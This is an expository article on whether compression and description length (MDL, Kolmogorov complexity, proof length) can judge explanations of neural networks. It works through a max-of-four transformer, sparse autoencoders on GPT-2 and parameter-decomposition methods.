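# Compression, description length and proof length as criteria for explaining neural networks

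## What does it mean to explain a network by describing it more briefly?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, its weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. The trained network combines each input with its weights, layer by layer, producing intermediate numbers called activations and, at the last layer, the output. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the output is right. Anyone who has the weights can inspect every step of this computation, but reading them gives almost no idea why the network produces its answers.

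Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn a network's weights and activations into explanations that people can use. They have many methods for producing these explanations but no agreed way to judge them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research teams explained the same model, trained on an algorithmic task, with contradictory mechanisms, though each explanation looked valid by itself.

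One proposed test of an explanation is that it should be shorter than the thing it explains. A child who knows how to multiply has something that a child who has memorised a multiplication table lacks, and part of the difference is that the method is shorter than the table. The idea comes from statistics and the theory of computation, and is older than most work on neural networks. To apply it to a network, we have to decide what to describe, what language to describe it in, and how to measure the description's length.

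### A network that picks the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 networks to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each network is a transformer, the type behind most current language models, but with only one layer. It has 8,320 weights: 128 for the four positions in the input, 2,048 for the 64 possible integers, 4,096 for the attention mechanism (through which one position draws on the others) and 2,048 for turning the result into an answer. The networks' average accuracy over all possible inputs is 99.92 percent.

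The longest of three descriptions of such a network is a lookup table. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and an answer between 0 and 63 takes 6 bits, so the table takes about 100.7 million bits. The weights, at 32 bits each, take 266,240 bits, about 1/378 as many, provided the reader already knows how to run a transformer. The sentence "output the largest number" has 25 characters, so it takes 200 bits at 8 bits per character.

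The sentence is not quite true of the network, which at 99.92 percent accuracy gets about 13,400 inputs wrong. A list of these exceptions, with 24 bits to name each input and 6 bits for the wrong answer, would take about 400,000 bits, more than the weights. A code that exploits the rarity of the errors would need roughly 240,000 bits, still nearly as much as the weights. (These figures are for average accuracy; the 151 networks vary a good deal in how many errors they make.) So the sentence is a much shorter explanation than the weights only for someone who does not care about the errors. It also doesn't describe how the network works, since a program that sorted the four numbers would fit it as well as one that compared them in pairs.

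### Description length and the two-part code

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to transmit it in an agreed code. A message that first states a rule and then supplies whatever the rule gets wrong is a two-part code, and the minimum description length principle (MDL) recommends the rule that makes the whole message shortest. In the notation of Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the quantity to minimise is

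L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the number of bits that describe the data D to a receiver who already has H. His main example is a curve through scattered points. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, which leaves almost nothing for the second part of the message, but each extra coefficient lengthens the first. A straight line is cheap to state and leaves large deviations to transmit. The minimum usually lies in between, at a fairly simple curve with a small error, and such a curve also tends to predict new points better than one that hits every old point.

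The second term has a natural code. If the data have probability P(D | H) under the hypothesis, an efficient code uses −log₂ P(D | H) bits to encode them. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and an outcome with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Choosing a code for the first term is harder. Grünwald notes that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, so without a principle for choosing the code, the result risks becoming arbitrary. Jorma Rissanen, who founded the approach, favoured codes that perform well in the worst case. The encyclopedia entry *Minimum Description Length Principle* credits his 1978 paper with a general way of using two-part codes to build codes that come close to the best achievable length for a whole class of possible sources.

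Hinton and van Camp applied the principle to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the inputs of a set of training examples, but only the sender has the correct outputs. The sender trains a network whose design they agreed on beforehand, then transmits its weights and the gap between the network's output and the correct output on each example. The receiver runs the network and adds the gaps to recover the correct outputs exactly. Sending the weights shortens the total message only if the weights take up fewer bits than they save on the gaps.

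Many of those bits specify the weights more precisely than necessary, because some weights can change considerably with little effect on the output. Hinton and van Camp therefore let the sender describe a weight by a bell curve of possible values. The sender uses random bits to pick a precise value from the curve and transmits it. Once the receiver has the correct outputs, he can repeat the training, reconstruct the curve and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits count as a separate message, so we subtract them from the description length, and a weight with a wide curve adds few bits to the total. By this measure, the 266,240 bits of the largest-number network are only the size of a storage format, and the weights may have a much shorter description.

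Hinton and van Camp wanted to keep networks from overfitting small data sets, and they treated the network as the hypothesis and the training examples as the data. When we explain a network, the network, or something about it, becomes the data. The explanation becomes the hypothesis, and it must shorten the description of the data by more than its own length.

### The shortest program

Any particular code misses some regularities. The most permissive code is a general-purpose programming language, where any program that prints an object and halts counts as a description of it. The length of the shortest such program is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, an idea that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached independently in the 1960s. Grünwald illustrates it with strings of 10,000 binary digits. One line of code can print a string that repeats 0001 throughout. For a record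 of fair coin tosses, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole string. A random string with four times as many zeros as ones falls in between, since the imbalance alone allows a code of about 7,200 bits.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Anyone with a program in language A can run it in language B by putting an interpreter for A in front of it. The interpreter's length is the same for every program, so an object's complexities in the two languages differ by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for a very long object, but it can be far larger than the complexity of a short one. An interpreter can easily take more than 266,240 bits, so the theorem barely limits how much the choice of language matters for the largest-number network. The sentence describing that network is short partly because English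 already has the word "largest".

A worse difficulty is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that short program would itself be a description of the string, and far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. A search through programs can still approximate the complexity from above by finding shorter and shorter descriptions. According to *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), however, the search is far too slow to be useful, and in general nobody can tell whether the latest description is close to the shortest.

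Finding a short description of a network proves that one exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists. Practical versions of MDL avoid this problem by using restricted languages in which the shortest description is always computable, but they miss some regularities as a result.

### Weights, activations, function or a single property

The phrase "shorter than the network" is ambiguous until we specify the target of the explanation. If the target is the weights, the description has to reproduce 8,320 particular numbers, exactly or within some tolerance, in fewer than 266,240 bits. The sentence about the largest number helps little here. Gross and colleagues trained their 151 networks on the same task from different random seeds, and the sentence fits all of them about equally well, so it cannot identify the weights of any one.

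A network has activations only when it is run on an input. In the largest-number network, 128 numbers of 32 bits each enter the attention mechanism on each input, which makes 4,096 bits per input and about 69 billion bits over all possible inputs. The network itself is a tiny description by comparison, because its weights and a loop over the inputs can regenerate all of these activations. An explanation of activations is therefore usually compared with the raw activations rather than with the weights. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) count the bits in another two-part message, made up of the encoded activations and the decoder that approximately reconstructs the originals from them.

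When the target is the input-output function, the network's internals don't matter, and any program with the same outputs is acceptable. The uncompressed form is then the lookup table, so the weights are already a large compression. A description shorter than the network has to improve on the weights, and the 13,400 errors make a large difference to that comparison.

A single property of a network, such as its accuracy of 99.92 percent, takes only a few bytes to state, but the argument that the figure is correct can be long or short. The crudest argument is to run the network on all 16,777,216 inputs and count the correct outputs.

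Many researchers want to find the network's computation, meaning the sequence of steps that leads from input to output. A short description of something else about the network, such as its weights, need not supply those steps. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which presents a method for splitting a language model's weights into components, acknowledges this about its own results. The method looks for short descriptions of the weights that matter on a given input, which serve only as a proxy for short descriptions of the operations that the network carries out with those weights.

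### Bits, proof steps and surprise

Description length is the obvious measure for weights, activations and functions, but it doesn't count running time, so a 200-bit program that runs for a century still counts as 200 bits. Chaitin (2002) defends this in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, arguing that the amount of information in a theory matters more than the time it takes to calculate the consequences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish description length from both Kolmogorov complexity and a count of the entities an explanation posits, and warn that different forms of simplicity may rank the same explanations differently.

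Proof length does account for time. It suits a target such as accuracy, where the question is how much computation a guarantee requires. Gross and colleagues estimate proof length by counting the arithmetic operations needed to compute a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and they use it to test whether understanding a network makes proofs shorter.

A proof may be infeasible for large networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, works on explanations that are mathematical arguments but not proofs, so further information can overturn them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* measures an explanation by its total surprise, also in bits. Total surprise is the coincidences in the argument itself plus whatever remains surprising about the network's behaviour to someone who has accepted the argument.

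### Comprehension as compression

Chaitin finds an early form of the link between brevity and understanding in Leibniz, who remarked in 1686 that any world God made would have been orderly, because some rule fits any world, and that things which follow an extremely complex rule pass for irregular. Calling something lawful is therefore uninformative unless the law is simple. In Chaitin's modern version, a theory is a program that calculates the observations, and comprehending the observations means compressing them. He calls observations random if no theory of them is smaller than the observations themselves.

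Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, bases a philosophical account of understanding on the same idea. On this account, one person understands an object better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can generate more information of the useful kind from an accurate representation with a shorter description length. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step in the middle. A practised logician can write out the same proof while remembering much less, by rebuilding it from an outline and a few general methods.

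The simplest objection is that a file can be compressed without being understood. A compression program shrinks the text of a novel by finding repeated strings and frequent letters, which neither requires nor provides an understanding of the plot. Someone could likewise zip the 8,320 weights of the largest-number network, perhaps save a few bits, and know no more about the network than before.

Wilkenfeld grants that not every compression improves understanding. He replies that understanding is a state of persons, so the compressions that matter are those from which a person could reconstruct the information. A computer can easily store a proof as a pattern in strings of symbols, but hardly anyone could remember it in that form. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies instead that it matters what the compression captures. Kepler's laws compress Tycho Brahe's observations using regularities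 in the motion of the planets, while a zip program uses shallow regularities among the symbols of a text. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also holds that compression is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, because the regularities must persist when conditions change and must not be accidents of one sample of data.

These replies save the thesis by requiring that a short description also be usable by people or concern the right regularities. Counting bits is then not enough to show that anyone has understood a network, and whether people can follow the shortest description becomes a separate question. The zip file does not count against the claim that compression is necessary. A researcher whose account of the weights takes as many bits as the weights themselves may have every number right but has not yet found a pattern in them.

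## How does description length decide which features explain a network's activations?

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 768 numbers. Most of them have no clear meaning on their own because each responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions in the 768-dimensional space that each stand for one property of the text, such as being in Arabic, and call these directions features. Many sets of features can reproduce the same activations about equally well, so researchers need a reason to prefer one set to another.

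### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a sparse code. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z whose entries are almost all zero. Its decoder stores one direction for each entry of z, multiplies each direction by its entry and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. These directions form the SAE's dictionary.

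Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two common ways to train an SAE. One minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the absolute values in z, and λ sets how hard training pushes those values towards zero. The other keeps the K largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. After training, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which an entry is large and describes what they have in common. One feature among the examples that Peng and colleagues collect responds to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in several languages.

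Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of features with non-zero activations per token. A low L0 means the reader has only a few features to examine on each token. But L0 can keep falling at the same reconstruction error as long as the dictionary grows. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one entry for every activation vector in the dataset. Then L0 is 1 and the error is zero, but the SAE has become a lookup table. This can happen because the sparsity objective penalizes the use of entries but not the size of the dictionary.

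### Counting the bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues add that missing charge by treating the SAE as the two-part message described earlier. For each token, the sender has to state which of the D dictionary entries are non-zero, at log₂ D bits each, and what their values are, at B bits each. This gives an upper bound on the description length per token:

DL ≲ L0 (B + log₂ D).

A wider dictionary may lower L0, but it raises log₂ D, so a dictionary of intermediate size usually gives the shortest message. The sender also transmits the decoder, but only once, so for a large dataset it adds a negligible number of bits per token. The comparison covers only SAEs whose loss stays within a tolerance ε. The loss can be the reconstruction error, or how much the language model's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

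Ayonrinde and colleagues require an explanation to be independently additive as well as short. If z is a sum of separate feature activations zᵢ, an explanation e is independently additive when e(z) ≈ Σ e(zᵢ), so that someone who understands each active feature separately also understands them together. Otherwise, a reader would have to learn how the features interact, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs. A decoder that only adds up directions meets this requirement, but a general nonlinear decoder does not, because the effect of one feature can depend on all the others.

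The requirement rules out some very good compressors. In *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026), a learned compressor encodes GPT-2 small's activations from an early layer in 150 bits per token, compared with 12,288 uncompressed, and the model predicts the next token as well as before. This code is far shorter than any SAE code discussed below, but the goal of saving bits doesn't ensure that people can learn what its parts mean one at a time.

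### Three codes for GPT-2

To show that SAEs compress, Ayonrinde and colleagues apply their formula to an existing SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Its dictionary has 25,000 entries, of which 65 are non-zero on an average token. Each non-zero entry takes 7 bits for its value and log₂(25,000) ≈ 14.6 bits to identify it, so the message takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

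The paper's third code is the lookup table. The SAE's training text came in sequences of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so a table with an entry for every possible sequence has 50,257¹²⁸ entries, and L0 is 1. The paper mistakenly multiplies the formula's two terms and reports a length of 13,993 bits per token for this case. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives 7 + 128 × log₂(50,257) ≈ 2,006 bits.

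With the correction, the SAE still gives the shortest description of the three, but its advantage over the lookup table is 30 percent rather than a factor of ten. It is also the only lossy one. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that it explains 93 percent of the variance in the activations, and they call the comparison slightly unfair for that reason.

The comparison may be more than slightly unfair. An ideal code for a normally distributed number needs ½ log₂(variance / permitted error) bits. If we allow the same 7 percent error in the raw activations, each number takes about 1.9 bits, and all 768 take at most about 1,470. The SAE's figure is also too high, because the order of the 65 active entries doesn't matter, and ignoring it saves about 300 bits. The SAE then needs roughly 1,100 bits, while an ideal code without features needs at most 1,470. The code without features would need fewer bits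 if most of the variance lay in a few directions, so we can't tell from these figures which code is shorter at equal error.

### When one feature becomes three

Larger dictionaries often contain several narrow versions of a feature that appears only once in a smaller dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. Some splits draw a real distinction, but others seem wasteful, like the dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts that Ayonrinde and colleagues mention. They use a small model to distinguish the two kinds of split.

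Suppose properties A and B are each present on 10 percent of tokens, independently of each other. An SAE can have one feature for each property and activate both when a token has both. Or it can have three features that never activate together: one for A without B, one for B without A, and one for both. The reconstruction is the same, but the three-feature version is sparser, with an average of 0.19 active features per token instead of 0.20. Splitting the features this way lowers the average whenever A and B sometimes occur together, so the sparsity objective always favors it in those cases.

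Let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the average number of bits needed to record whether an event with probability p has happened. Separate features for A and B, each active on 10 percent of tokens, take 2 × H(0.1) ≈ 0.938 bits per token. Three features, for "A alone", "B alone" and "both", take 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) ≈ 0.954 bits if A and B are independent, so the pair gives the shorter description. If A and B always occur together, the pair still takes 0.938 bits, but the three features take only 0.469, because the "alone" features never fire. The three features become the shorter description once A and B coincide on about 2.5 percent of tokens, compared with 1 percent by chance, which is a correlation of only about 0.16.

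These description lengths depend on coding each feature separately. The two versions carry the same information, so a code that exploited the relations between features would give them the same length at every level of correlation. Independent additivity determines which version is shorter, because it makes the sender use extra bits when separately coded features are related.

A more flexible code saves bits when features form a hierarchy. Every bird is an animal, so an ordinary SAE might learn one feature for birds and another for all other animals. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose first sending whether "animal" is active, then sending whether "bird" is active only if "animal" is. This always takes fewer bits, though the saving can be small. If 10 percent of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, the description length falls from 0.573 to 0.569 bits per token. By the sparsity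 criterion, the ordinary SAE's features are better, because a bird activates one feature instead of two.

### Handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities, kept those with the same reconstruction error on new images, and rounded the active values to about 5 bits, which hardly changed the error. They then computed each SAE's description length from how often each feature took each value.

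Narrow dictionaries with many active features had long descriptions because there were many values to send. Their features were small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns. Very wide and sparse dictionaries also had long descriptions, because identifying the active features took many bits, and their features looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The dictionary with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

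The result is encouraging, but the SAEs compressed images, not the activations of a network trained to recognize them. We think strokes are the right features because they look right to people, who know how digits are written, and nobody has comparable knowledge about layer 8 of GPT-2. The GPT-2 calculation also only compared the description length of one trained SAE with those of two extremes, and did not use description length to select among trained SAEs.

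### Concepts that occur together

Later work on SAEs for language models has questioned whether an efficient code has the right features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) built artificial activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE allowed 11 active entries recovered the true features. With only 5, training produced entries that mixed correlated features. This incorrect dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same sparsity, so ranking SAEs by error at a given sparsity would favor the wrong dictionary. Negative correlations also cause mixing. For example, a feature for French poetry may acquire a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter because the two rarely appear together.

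Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the overlap between dictionary directions to estimate the correct sparsity for SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. Their estimate matched the sparsity at which a few SAE features best predicted known properties of the text. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse, which agrees with the MDL view that more sparsity isn't always better.

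Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) give a more general argument in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. When two concepts often occur together, an SAE can represent both with one active entry for the combination, whereas separate entries would require two. They prove that the best SAE at a given sparsity mixes concepts whenever they coincide often enough, for idealised activations in which concepts are perpendicular directions that are either present or absent. Keeping the concepts separate then requires more active entries or increases the error.

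Both papers count active entries rather than bits, and Mencattini and colleagues assume that the sender and receiver already share the decoder. Their results therefore apply directly to sparsity, and to description length only by extension. The feature-splitting example suggests that they do extend, since merging two perfectly correlated properties halves the number of bits. But even if the merged feature gives the shortest code for the common text, it misrepresents the network if later layers treat A and B differently on the rare text where only one of them occurs.

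Mencattini and colleagues also checked nine common measures of SAE quality on Gemma SAEs and found that none clearly follows the trade-off they predict. A language model's score for how interpretable the features are moved in the opposite direction from the prediction in 89 percent of the relevant pairs for one type of SAE. They take this as evidence against the measures. It could also reflect a flaw in the test, because the theory concerns the best possible SAE at each sparsity and error, while the test compares trained SAEs, which may not be the best possible.

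### The cost of the dictionary

The SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers in its dictionary, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. By the paper's figures, it saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the raw activations, so the savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 39,000 tokens. Ignoring the decoder is therefore harmless when comparing the SAE with raw activations.

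Leaving the dictionary out of the message length matters more when we choose between dictionaries. Doubling the dictionary to 50,000 entries adds only one bit per active feature, so it shortens the message if L0 falls from 65 to 62. But someone who wants to understand the features then has twice as many to learn, and a larger dataset doesn't reduce that work. The lookup table is the extreme case, where 2,006 bits per token seems reasonable only because the total excludes a dictionary with more than 10⁶⁰⁰ entries. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) offers one remedy, which is to add a training penalty on every dictionary entry that any data point uses to the usual penalty on active entries.

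Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use a fuller count of description length to ask whether a feature should be a single direction. They count four parts: the choice of active features, the values of those features, the remaining error, and the dictionary, whose length they spread over all the tokens. They compare SAEs with dictionaries of blocks, each containing several directions that switch on together. Ayonrinde and colleagues had already noted that such groups are compatible with independent additivity.

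Blocks save bits mainly on the first part of the description, which identifies what is active. If each block has three directions, identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes log₂ C(8,192, 16) ≈ 164 bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Identifying the same 48 directions individually takes log₂ C(24,576, 48) ≈ 497 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error to transmit but require the sender to transmit more values. Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, and found that blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, usually with two to four directions per block. Description length changes little near its minimum, so they trust the advantage of blocks more than any exact block size.

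In InceptionV1, a second vision model, earlier researchers had found neurons and SAE features that each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles. Fel and colleagues found a single block that covers the full circle, with position inside the block representing the angle. This is the clearest case so far in which a method that saves bits also gives a simpler account of a network, but language models may differ from vision models.

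### Reconstruction error

An SAE explains only the part of the activations that it reconstructs. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the remaining error in SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models. They fitted a linear map to predict this error from the original activations, and it accounted for 15 to 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. This predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow, so it probably includes features that a larger SAE would learn.

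The part of the error that the map cannot predict is harder to reduce. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude at the same sparsity. A better method for choosing the active entries reduced the total error slightly but left this part almost unchanged. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts separately, the SAE for the unpredictable part reconstructed less of its input and found features that were harder to interpret. Leaving out the unpredictable part still harms the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

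Reducing the error from 7 percent of the variance to 1 percent takes up to 1.4 extra bits per number, according to the formula for normally distributed numbers. That is up to about 1,080 bits per token in GPT-2 small. If the error has no pattern, an SAE that needs 1,405 bits to explain 93 percent of the variance needs nearly 2,500 to explain 99 percent. A description length that allows an error tolerance ε doesn't count those extra bits, so it means little unless the tolerance is reported with it.

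The missing information also affects practical uses. Peng and colleagues discuss a study of classifiers on 113 tasks, such as telling from Gemma's activations whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the activations directly. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original, but they think SAEs are still good for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

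A limit on squared error does not ensure that a code keeps the information the network uses. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves that two reconstructions with the same squared error and sparsity can preserve different information, measured by what a linear rule can predict from them. For layer 8 of GPT-2 small, adding a term to the training objective reduced the distortion of such predictions by about 11 percent without raising the reconstruction error. But the resulting sparse autoencoders did worse on a test of whether GPT-2, running on the reconstruction, could still identify which of two people a sentence refers to.

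### Activations and computation

Like the largest-number network, GPT-2 can regenerate its activations from its inputs. If the decoder's length isn't counted, the sender needs to transmit only the text, which takes 15.6 bits per token, about a ninetieth of the SAE's 1,405 bits. Only independent additivity rules out this code, because GPT-2's layers do much more than add up a fixed direction for each token.

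An SAE for layer 8 lists the features present there, but it doesn't describe how the earlier layers computed them or what the later layers do with them. Two networks that produced the same layer 8 activations through different computations would get the same SAE and the same description length, so a description has to include the weights to tell them apart.

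## Can a network's weights be divided into parts that take little to describe?

A network has the same weights for every input, but its output on a given input may depend on only a few of them. A language model predicting the next word of a poem presumably doesn't need the weights it uses to close brackets in code. In parameter decomposition, researchers try to split the weights into simple parts so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. If such a split exists, the parts needed for one input have a much shorter description than the full list of weights.

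### Components that add up to the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and write it as a sum of C components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Each component has as many entries as θ, so it can include weights from several neurons or layers, and components can overlap. Braun and colleagues require that the components add up to the original weights, that as few as possible be needed to reproduce the output on any one input, and that each be as simple as possible.

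They measure simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix responds to one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output, so two lists of numbers describe it. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, that means 3,840 numbers instead of 2.36 million. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. The description length for an input x is then

DL(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α · rank(P_c)),

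where the sum runs over the components active on x. It takes log₂ C bits to identify a component and α bits to record how strongly each of its rank-one parts contributes.

Suppose there are 1,024 components and α is 8. Two active rank-one components take 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits. Merging them into one rank-two component reduces this to 10 + 16 = 26 bits. But when the network needs only one of the two, the merged component still takes 26 bits, while a separate component would take 18. Merging therefore saves bits if the network needs both on more than 44 percent of the inputs where it needs either. A larger α raises this threshold. If α is zero, the shortest description merges everything into one component, which is the original network.

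Training can't minimise this length directly, because rank and the number of active components change in jumps. Braun and colleagues use three loss terms instead:

- The first is the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- For the second, the method estimates from gradients how much each component affects the output, keeps the k most important ones, and runs the network again with only those. The loss is the difference between the two outputs.
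- The third replaces the rank of each active component with Σ|λ|ᵖ, where the λ are the strengths of its rank-one parts and p is below 1. This pushes weak parts towards zero.

A decomposition can have low values on all three measures without explaining the network. For example, its components could be any set of unrelated networks that each perform one of the original network's tasks, plus a last component equal to θ minus their sum. These components add up to exactly θ and each input needs only one of them, but they needn't resemble anything in the original network. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues want the output to stay the same when any combination of unused components is partly or fully removed. Their gradient estimates only approximate this condition.

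### Small networks with known answers

Braun and colleagues tested the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), on networks small enough that they knew what it should find. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs the inputs, which works because most of them are zero at any time. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Each input has its own column in the 2 × 5 weight matrix, so APD should find five components, each containing one column. Its components pointed in almost the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11 percent too short. With 40 inputs and 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were 6.5 percent too short.

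The five columns contain ten weights, as many as the whole matrix, so this decomposition shortens the description of what the network does on one input but not the description of the network itself. The example is also easy. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) objects that each weight here serves only one circuit (a set of weights that performs one job), whereas circuits in real networks very probably share weights.

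A second network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It has only 50 neurons, so the computations have to share them. For each input, APD found a component that used the same neurons as the original network uses for that input. When Braun and colleagues removed half the components, the output usually changed little if they kept those for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if the removed half included them. Some components also computed part of the output for a second input, and this happened more often when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

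The right answer for this network is less certain. Braun and colleagues suspected that it might not use superposition in the usual sense, and *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) concludes that it probably does not. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) changes the training loss to obtain a version that probably does. The researchers worked out how that version computes its outputs and plan to use it to test parameter decomposition.

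APD was too fragile and too computationally demanding for larger networks. On a hand-built network that computes four trigonometric functions, small changes in the training settings led to very different results. Braun and colleagues show the best decomposition from many runs, and even that one puts some weights in the wrong component. Because every component has as many entries as θ, 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would contain 280 billion numbers. The measure of simplicity is also flawed because rank depends on how a network is divided into layers, so the same computation can count as more complex when it is spread over two layers instead of one.

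### Testing what the network can do without

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduces the cost by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which are much smaller than APD's components. It also replaces the gradient estimates with a second network that gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. Training multiplies the subcomponent by

g + (1 − g)r,

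where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and penalises any change in the output. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full. The unrelated networks in the earlier counterexample would fail this test, because they would spoil the output whenever they were partly switched on.

The method recovers the columns of the superposition network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that the method is less sensitive to training settings than APD and works on slightly larger models. Other researchers later applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small, but did not check whether the worst combinations of removals changed the output.

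That check is the main addition in adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. VPD also searches for the values of r that change the output most, because random sampling rarely finds the worst combination. A further penalty discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated computations. It grows slightly faster than frequency of use, so a subcomponent that matters on half of all tokens is penalized more than two that each matter on a quarter are together. The researchers justify this by arguing that an error in a subcomponent's weights does harm on every token that needs it, so weights used more often need more bits of precision.

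### A language model with 67 million parameters

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of the subcomponents are in use, and the model needs 205 of them for an average token.

Many of the subcomponents have a recognisable role. In the second layer's attention mechanism, one responds to forms of "to be" and another to words such as "there" and "it" that often come before those forms. Together they help the model distinguish "there is" from "it is". Most attention subcomponents are spread over several attention heads, which researchers usually study one at a time.

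The model's loss is 2.71. It rises to 2.72 with all the subcomponents present, and to 2.94 with only those that have non-zero importance on each token. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training, so the short description leaves out much of what the model learned afterwards. This is still a good result by current standards. The researchers cite an SAE with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and raised the loss to its level at about 10 percent of GPT-4's training, though the two models may not be comparable. They also compared VPD with transcoders, which are related to SAEs and approximate what a layer does to its input. VPD had a lower loss for the same number of active parts when each method used its standard training objective, but not when the objectives were matched.

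VPD avoids the feature splitting that makes SAE dictionaries hard to interpret. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from above) when the number available increased eightfold. If VPD split a subcomponent into several narrow versions, the versions marked as unused could still switch on during training and make the output too large.

The decomposition does much worse when the researchers search for harmful removals. The KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unused subcomponents therefore changes the predictions a great deal. This weakens the case for adding up explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole network, because a subcomponent that one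 explanation leaves out may still affect the result. The researchers don't want complete robustness, since a search can also exploit harmless noise, but they have no firm rule for how much is enough.

### Counting the whole description

The 205 subcomponents needed on an average token contain at most 787,000 numbers, less than 3 percent of the 28 million decomposed weights. This is a large reduction, but the count leaves out the description length of the full set of subcomponents, just as the SAE formula leaves out that of the dictionary.

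The length of the subcomponents' description matters if the explanation is of the network itself. In the second layer, the subcomponents in use contain about 2.4 million numbers, a third as many as the layer's 7.1 million weights. The first layer uses far more subcomponents, and they contain more numbers than the layer has weights. Over all four layers, the total is between 19 and 37 million numbers, depending on how many of the subcomponents belong to attention matrices, which are smaller. It is therefore unclear whether the decomposition is shorter than the weights, even before counting the weights it fails to reproduce.

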